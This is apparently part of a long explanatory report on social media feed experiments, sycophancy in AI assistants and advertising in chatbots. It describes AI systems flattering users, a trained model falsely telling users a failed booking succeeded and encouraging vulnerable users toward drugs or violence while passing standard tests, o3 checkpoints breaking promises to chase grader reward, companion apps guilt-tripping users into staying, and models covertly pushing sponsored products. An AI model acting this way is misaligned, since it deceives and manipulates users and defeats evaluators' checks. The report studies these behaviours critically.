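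A null result is less surprising given how little the slanted lists changed what people watched. They raised the share of like-minded videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to a half of one video per person over four choices. Liu and colleagues say their results count against the claim that YouTube radicalises large numbers of people, but can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a few susceptible people.

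### Leaving the platform

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay people to stop using a platform. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports one such experiment from the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier ones. On average, leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect an effect that small, so single studies will often miss it.

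People who left Facebook also knew less about the news. The evidence on politics is mixed. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. According to the plaintiffs' brief in the federal lawsuits over addictive design, people who briefly stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. Meta says it ended the research because the method was flawed.

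All such studies are flawed because participants know they have quit. Someone who has heard for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Quitting also removes friends' messages, advertising and notifications along with the ranking, so researchers can't tell which of them was responsible for the result. Gauthier and colleagues, who changed only the ranking, found no significant effect on well-being.

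### How small an effect these studies could detect

At the usual significance level, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies this multiple to the published figures.

| Experiment | Effect found | Effect it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| TV episode, high or low prediction | 0.70 rating points | 0.71 |
| Facebook, fewer positive posts | 0.10 percentage points fewer positive words | 0.05 |
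| Facebook, voting message in 2010 | 0.39 percentage points | 0.48 |
| Facebook, voting message in 2012 | 0.24 percentage points | 0.29 |
| X, ranking switched on | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.12 |
| X, ranking switched off | 0.02 standard deviations (not significant) | 0.06 |
| X, fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees | 2.8 |
| X, more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees | 3.3 |

Several of the effects are too small for the experiment to detect reliably. If hiding hostile posts really makes people 2.1 degrees warmer, a trial like that of Piccardi and colleagues would find a significant effect only about 56 percent of the time, so a repeat could easily miss it without contradicting the original. Estimates that barely reach significance also tend to be too large, because smaller estimates from similar trials don't reach it.

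The null result for switching X's ranking off is more informative, since that part of the study had three times as many people and could have detected an effect half as large as that of switching it on. The YouTube experiments could detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on their 0-to-1 scale. Comparing two equal groups drawn from the 23,377 people in the 2020 trial of like-minded sources could reveal an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations. The five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which a trial the size of the 2020 one could have missed.

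### Why the results disagree

Sample size explains only part of the conflict, because the studies also measured different things. Party loyalty forms over decades, while opinions about a current war or court case can change in weeks. Gauthier and colleagues found movement only in opinions about policy and current events. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but by targeting posts that express contempt for it.

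None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether small effects add up. Suppose a feed shifts opinion by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, which is too small for nearly all of these trials to detect. If the shifts accumulate, they reach 0.4 after five years, more than three times the effect Gauthier and colleagues found. If each one fades before the next, the total stays near 0.02.

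Most trials also change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone, so they can miss effects that spread between people. In the voting experiment, people in the control group had about as many friends who got the message as anyone else did, so comparing the groups captured only the 60,000 votes from the direct effect and missed the 280,000 that came through friends. Milli and colleagues point out that such trials also miss any effect of ranking on what people post. If Facebook's 2018 formula led parties to write angrier posts, participants in the 2020 trials could see those posts whichever feed they had.

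Measured effects also depend on the period studied. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed on X month by month. The simulated feed reduced users' engagement with political leaders on average but increased it in about a third of the months, so two trials run at different times could reach opposite conclusions.

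Researchers can rarely repeat such trials. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so nobody can now run the 2026 study's intervention there. Twelve of that study's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all its measurements came from Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and controlled the text, but the project's independent evaluator had earlier described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

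Browser extensions avoid that dependence, but they reach only people who install them. The best way to measure slow effects would be to survey a large random group that a platform has kept on a different feed for years. Twitter had such a group, nearly 2 million accounts with a chronological feed, but *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* used it to measure which politicians the ranking favoured, not what the users believed.

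## AI assistants trained on users' approval

A feed can only choose among things other people have made, but an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude writes a new reply to whatever each user has just brought up. Training rewards replies that people approve of, and an assistant can win approval by being useful or by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant sacrifices accuracy or a user's own interests to please or agree with that user.

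### How approval enters training and release decisions

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines similar training for assistants in general. The process is roughly as follows.

1. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers, written by people or by earlier models.
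2. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict which reply they will choose.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can mix several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
4. Staff run the new version on fixed sets of test questions and chat with it themselves.
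5. A small share of real users gets the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

A common kind of preference model gives each reply a score *r*, and predicts that a person will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If raters choose a flattering reply over a blunt one 62 percent of the time, the flattering reply's score is about 0.5 higher. Reinforcement learning favours the higher score, so the assistant can learn to flatter nearly every user even though only a modest majority of raters preferred flattery, unless another part of the reward offsets the difference.

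As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each score gets, so an assistant can end up flattering people without anyone deciding that it should. In a hypothetical example, a blunt reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has 70 percent of the weight, the blunt reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

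| Evidence of approval | Where it enters | Nearest equivalent in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' comparisons | Reward in training | Quality ratings and surveys |
| Users' thumbs up or down | Reward in training, and A/B tests | Likes and "not interested" |
| Return visits | A/B tests before release | Retention |

Paid ratings, users' thumbs-ups and return visits differ in whether the system gains when the user changes. A paid rater usually judges a reply and moves on, so the model can get a higher rating by making a wrong answer sound right, but not by giving the rater a new habit. A thumbs-up comes from the person being advised, so if the assistant talks that person into a bad plan and the person is pleased, the rating rewards the assistant for it. Return visits can influence the assistant even when they aren't part of the reward, because the company can use them to choose which version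 to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, when its default model was GPT-4o. For an update that April, engineers changed how the model used memory, recent data and user feedback, partly by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off, because its replies were too geared toward prolonging the conversation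 and praised people extravagantly.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's managers relied on good numbers over a few colleagues' impressions.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and complaints began at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later described more serious behaviour, including replies that fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

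OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the thumbs data had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Both accounts describe the kind of shift in weights that reverses the order of the two replies in the example above.

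The A/B test measured whether people liked HH, and on average they did. A larger test of the same kind would have given OpenAI more confidence in the release. OpenAI also needed a measurement of something other than liking, and only the testers whose judgment it overruled were supplying one.

The rollback did not undo all the sycophantic updates. It restored the previous version, GG, from late March, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better than older versions at maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default.

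### Return visits as a yardstick

In early 2023, OpenAI started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and some of its researchers asked why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. A spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for someone who returns each morning with a new spreadsheet problem, but not for someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours a day about a delusion.

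The Times found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse. Many of the conversations also ran for weeks, while HH was in use for only a few days. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot, that figure can't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

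Research from before the update has the same limitation. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst outcomes. The MIT Media Lab cautions that the link is a correlation. People who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Many users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. At the time, 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at around 100,000 people.

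### What a model learns when thumbs-up is the only goal

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

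The model started out well behaved, but in each setting it learned to raise its ratings within a few rounds of training. When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme. When a flight booking failed, it told users it had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. When users in a therapy-style chat said they wanted to go back to drugs or violence, it encouraged them.

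Most real people would object to harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful validation, and gave these users backgrounds that hinted at this tendency. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 percent of users are gameable. Honest advice pleases 90 percent of ordinary users and 10 percent of gameable ones, while harmful validation pleases 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of gameable ones. A model that is honest with everyone earns approval in 88.4 percent of conversations, and one that validates everyone earns it in 11.6 percent. A model that validates only the gameable users earns it in 90 percent. That is less than two points higher than with honesty towards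 everyone, yet every gameable user gets harmful advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one trained on users of whom 2 percent were gameable, because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, didn't help much. The researchers then tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

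Nobody has repeated this targeting experiment on real users, which would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers instructed them to, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. Companies also combine user ratings with other rewards, which the researchers deliberately left out. The second question in the first section was whether training can find the gain, and the experiment clearly shows that it can with a simple method and a small model. The experiment doesn't measure how many real users reward bad advice.

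### What agreement does to people

Real users do reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault in a dispute. When the forum had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 51 percent of the time.

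The researchers then had 800 people talk to an AI about a conflict from their own lives. Half got an AI about as sycophantic as commercial models, and the other half got one that disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people with the sycophantic AI felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the AI again.

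This is more direct evidence than most feed experiments offer, because the same conversations that changed people's judgment also raised the scores a company would look at. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement, since an AI that scolds people probably moves them in the opposite direction. The experiment also measured only people's intentions, right after one chat.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI over three weeks, with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social contacts afterwards, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. They became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, become less humble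 about their opinions or start to rate themselves above average. In a separate test, 500 people tried three unlabelled styles, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, and finds manipulative design and game-like rewards in the five it examined.

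Many users of AI companion apps say goodbye before closing them, which signals that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate a user who chatted briefly with each of six apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4 percent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative responses.

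They then tried the tactics on 1,161 people, who had finished a required 15-minute chat and were free to go.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| One more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the person's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
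| Protesting that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it needs the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed longest out of curiosity and sent many of the extra messages out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app. The tactics would do well in a test that counted minutes per session but might fail one that ran for several months.

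Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in interviews with 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions asked for care, pushed the relationship forward and started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample was small and recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is.

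Neither study had access to the companies' internal workings, so neither could establish where the clinging behaviour came from. A developer may have written it into a character, or training on engagement may have produced it. The model may also have imitated fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model can pick up manipulative habits from human writing without any incentive to use them.

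### Models that work out what the grader wants

Much of a modern assistant's training no longer depends on people's opinions. An automated grader checks, for example, whether a program passes its tests, and a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of the task itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

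A model whose goal is to do the job well and one whose goal is a high grade act alike as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell these goals apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

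A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training, though the trend was weaker on some other tasks. This is close to the test of intent from the first section, which is to change what a behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts.

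OpenAI never released these versions, and the grader was not a user. The result is still relevant to training on users' approval, because a model that has learned a general habit of predicting what will score well could also apply it to customers who rate its answers with a thumbs-up button.

### Whether assistants will repeat the history of feeds

An assistant has more ways to influence a person than a feed does. It can write the argument most likely to persuade them, remember what they confided last week, and answer their objections. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 users. The share of conversations where users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. Users followed 43 percent of suggestions overall, and they disclosed more personal information over time. Many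 of the suggestions were probably harmless offers to draw up a table or shorten a letter, and longer conversations give ChatGPT more chances to make them.

People who expect AI assistants to follow the same path as feeds can point to the incentives. Users prefer agreement, companies count return visits as success, and OpenAI responded to a safer but less popular model by setting a growth target. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb a behaviour that attracts users. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in separate feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average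 when users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgment, often with signs of regret.

The same study also found evidence for the opposite view. It sampled 32 replies to each of 360 risky prompts and used a standard preference model, of the kind used in training, to pick the best. Stronger selection did not make the harmful kind of reply much more or less common. Raw thumbs data would have favoured such replies, so a company's other training goals can evidently offset some of the effect of user approval, though here they did not reverse it.

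Those who doubt that history will repeat also point to how assistants earn money. A subscriber pays the same for five minutes a day as for five hours, and the heavier user costs more to serve. Someone who pays for working code will notice when it fails. These are real differences from an ad-funded feed, but a subscription business still depends on people not leaving. Of the five companion apps that used manipulative farewells, three carried advertising and two, Replika and Character.ai, relied on paid features. Replika manipulated users in 31 percent of farewells and Character.ai in 26.5 percent, both more often than Chai, which had advertising. Rewarding task success also creates its own problems, as the o3 versions that broke their promises show.

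OpenAI also publishes the rules it wants its models to follow, whereas Facebook's weights became known through a leak. The October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built on five values that include honesty and human agency. The first is faithfulness to what people intend, and the spec treats their instructions as usually the best guide to that intent. An assistant that follows such rules would tell the café's founder about the soggy cereal.

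OpenAI's rules in April 2025 also discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it, and the company released HH despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its release tests and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B results are good. It reversed HH within days, while Facebook took years to stop rewarding the angry reaction. But HH had embarrassed the company publicly. The promise would be harder to keep if only OpenAI could see the A/B results and they showed that a slightly less obvious flatterer brought a few more people back each day.

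## Advertising inside AI assistants

Every message from a non-paying user costs an assistant's owner money, and advertising is one way to recover it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that two days before the announcement, Google had insisted it had no current plans for ads in its assistant app, Gemini.

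A company can sell space beside an assistant's answer, as search engines do, or let advertisers pay to change what the answer recommends. OpenAI sells the space and promises that advertisers have no influence over the answer. That promise matters because, in experiments, promoting products in the assistant's own words changed people's choices far more than placing them prominently on the screen.

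### ChatGPT's ads since February 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, and that people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI also shows no ads to users who are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Ads appear below the reply as cards labelled as sponsored, with a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery.

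By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. A rate of $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, whereas Meta's advertising brought in about $17 per daily user in the third quarter alone. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT users pay for an ad-free plan or lived in countries without ads at the time, but it suggests that OpenAI could try to earn much more.

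OpenAI has loosened its ad rules. At launch, it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the company accepted some ads for health and financial products, and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI still says it keeps ads out of sensitive conversations, so even a permitted ad for a health product should not appear beside a conversation about an illness.

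Ads in ChatGPT used to appear only below replies. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced larger picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the format as advertising in the processing time between prompts.

How often people see ads depends on what they ask. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Evertune, which sells AI marketing software, found ads in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* describes a later test in which ads appeared in 72 percent of responses to prompts worded like a shopper's, such as those that asked where to buy something or gave a price limit. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth in advertising, because the second covers only shopping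 prompts.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. It now runs a relevance-weighted second-price auction, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. As in the search auctions described earlier, a more relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid. OpenAI has not published how heavily it weights relevance.

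Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay each time an ad is shown or each time it is clicked. OpenAI added bidding per click in May 2026 (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*) and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Advertisers can also have the system aim for conversions, such as purchases, while still paying per click. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* reports that brands can upload lists of customers' email addresses to choose who sees their ads. The focus of ChatGPT advertising moved from showing ads to getting clicks to making sales in less than a year, a shift that took search advertising about a decade.

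Advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints" rather than bidding on keywords. The hints describe in ordinary language the conversations where a product might be useful. The system compares these hints, the ad and the advertiser's web page with the current conversation. If the user has left personalisation on, it also draws on their wider use of ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model infers what the person wants over several turns.

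The match between an ad and a user's question can be indirect. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT how to build muscle. The reply discussed protein, and one of the ads was for high-protein meals from the delivery company HelloFresh, though the user had not asked about meals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hints help an advertiser, using their own ranking models because outsiders can't run ChatGPT's. Adding hints to one ad raised it by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the dataset. In one set-up, a hundred hints raised an ad by about three places. Only one ad in each comparison got new hints, so the gains would probably shrink once every advertiser wrote them. The hints that worked described products and also moments in people's lives, such as the hours after strength training. Describing such moments can make an ad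 more useful, but an advertiser could also describe moments when people are easy to sell to.

### Who is shown the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first large study of these ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa presented the work in October through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026).

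Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers used neighbourhood statistics to create 91 test accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about three ads per hundred conversations. Retailers and companies in the information sector supplied roughly 57 percent of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a single product, and all were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text.

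Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of getting an ad by 0.98. If accounts from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 3 percent of conversations, accounts from a neighbourhood at $100,000 would be expected to see them in about 1.1 percent.

The audit can't show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, the system may have assigned the audiences different values, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. Test accounts also don't buy anything, so the study measured who gets ads, not how the ads affect people.

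### Microsoft, Google, Meta and the ad-free assistants

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the companies' own documentation as of May 2026. The table gives its findings for ChatGPT's main rivals.

| Service | Paid ads | Stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation can trigger an ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
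| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Above, below and, in some markets, inside the summary | Ads come from existing search and shopping campaigns through the usual auction |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Chats may be used to personalise ads across Meta's apps |
| Perplexity | None | Software ranks the product listings, and advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
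| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

Copilot's ads are separate from its answers, but its "ad voice" uses the conversation to promote each ad, which an ordinary banner can't do. Google puts some ads inside its AI summaries, but it sells advertisers ad space, not sentences in the summary's text.

Meta can profit from a conversation without putting an ad in it. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking boots may later see ads for boots on Instagram. An assistant that supplies such information is more valuable to its owner when people reveal more about themselves, so the owner has a reason to encourage them to keep talking even if advertisers never influence its replies.

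Perplexity, an AI search service, used to sell ads but stopped, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a personal guide. Anthropic's promise about Claude is the broadest in the table. It removes the advertiser's interest from the conversation, but not the pressure towards sycophancy. A company can also change its mind. Companies now experimenting with sponsored content in chats once called such advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

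### When the assistant does the selling

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments on what happens when an assistant promotes products in its own words. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored" without telling the participants, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

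Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. The others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and swiped through its recommendations. In one version, the sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In another, the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose them. A third version added an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in a fourth the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

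Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
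| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing search with chat raised the share by 4.4 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Telling the model to persuade raised it by another 34 points, or about one choice in three, yet only 22 percent of the people it tried to persuade reported any bias. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

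Labels helped people recognise the promotion but did little to stop it working. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, labels might reduce the share by as much as 12 points, but even then about half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. Hiding the persuasion reduced the share far more, because a model that has to be subtle can't push as hard. A sponsor who cares only about sales would do better with a labelled pitch than a secret one.

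The participants didn't seem to feel cheated. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, and the conditions did not differ significantly. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion conditions kept theirs. People who had used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who had used search, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have found nothing wrong.

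This experiment probably understates the possible harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good on average as the others, and a participant who followed the model's advice lost little. The experiment probably also overstates how easily people are persuaded, because they may resist less when the product is free and worth about a dollar to them than when they are choosing a mortgage and have more reason to check the advice.

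Research on ads woven into ordinary answers has had similar results. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) had GPT-4 and another chatbot blend ads into unrelated text, and even people who had not been told to look for ads spotted them easily. Tang, Sun and colleagues had more success in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) with a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its reply. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants felt the chatbot had influenced their decisions. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than the choices people made in the book experiment. Qiu and Mei reviewed this research and conclude that woven-in ads often go unnoticed, and that people can find answers with ads at least as helpful as answers without them. Good targeting therefore makes an ad both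 more useful and harder to recognise.

Users and advertisers also want ads in different places. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same ad before, early in, late in or after each of 258 answers and asked people to compare the versions. People generally liked an answer less when the ad was easier to notice. Labelling the ad as sponsored shifted their preference towards the end of the answer, which is where ChatGPT puts most of its ads. If an advertiser wants more attention than that position gets, OpenAI can provide it only by making the answer somewhat worse for users.

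### Whose side the model takes

Researchers have also directly tested whether an assistant will work against its user for a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Addison Wu and colleagues gave 23 models instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. Unlike the readers in the book experiment, a traveller who took this advice would clearly be worse off.

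*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on twelve models and found that a short request for a table was enough to stop them from recommending the sponsored option, presumably because a table makes it hard to leave out the price. The request is easy to make, but only people who suspect that the advice is biased, or who already prefer tables, will make it.

The models were behaving as developers train them to, putting the instructions of the business that runs the assistant ahead of the user's. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that more than 10,000 websites already run chatbots from outside suppliers, many of them for customer service. A shop that runs its own chatbot can tell it to push the most profitable goods without buying an ad or showing a label. Customers expect a salesperson to favour the shop but may not expect it of a chatbot that sounds like a neutral adviser.

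Advertisers can also try to influence an assistant without help from the company that makes it. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies outside servers that supply AI agents with tools and insert ads into the results they return. A user could then get a paid recommendation even if the company has kept every promise about its own ads.

### Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?

The public evidence is consistent with OpenAI's promise. The audit found ads only outside the answers, and Qiu and Mei found no major company that openly sells ad placements inside generated text. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the promise, because an assistant that people don't trust is also worth less to advertisers.

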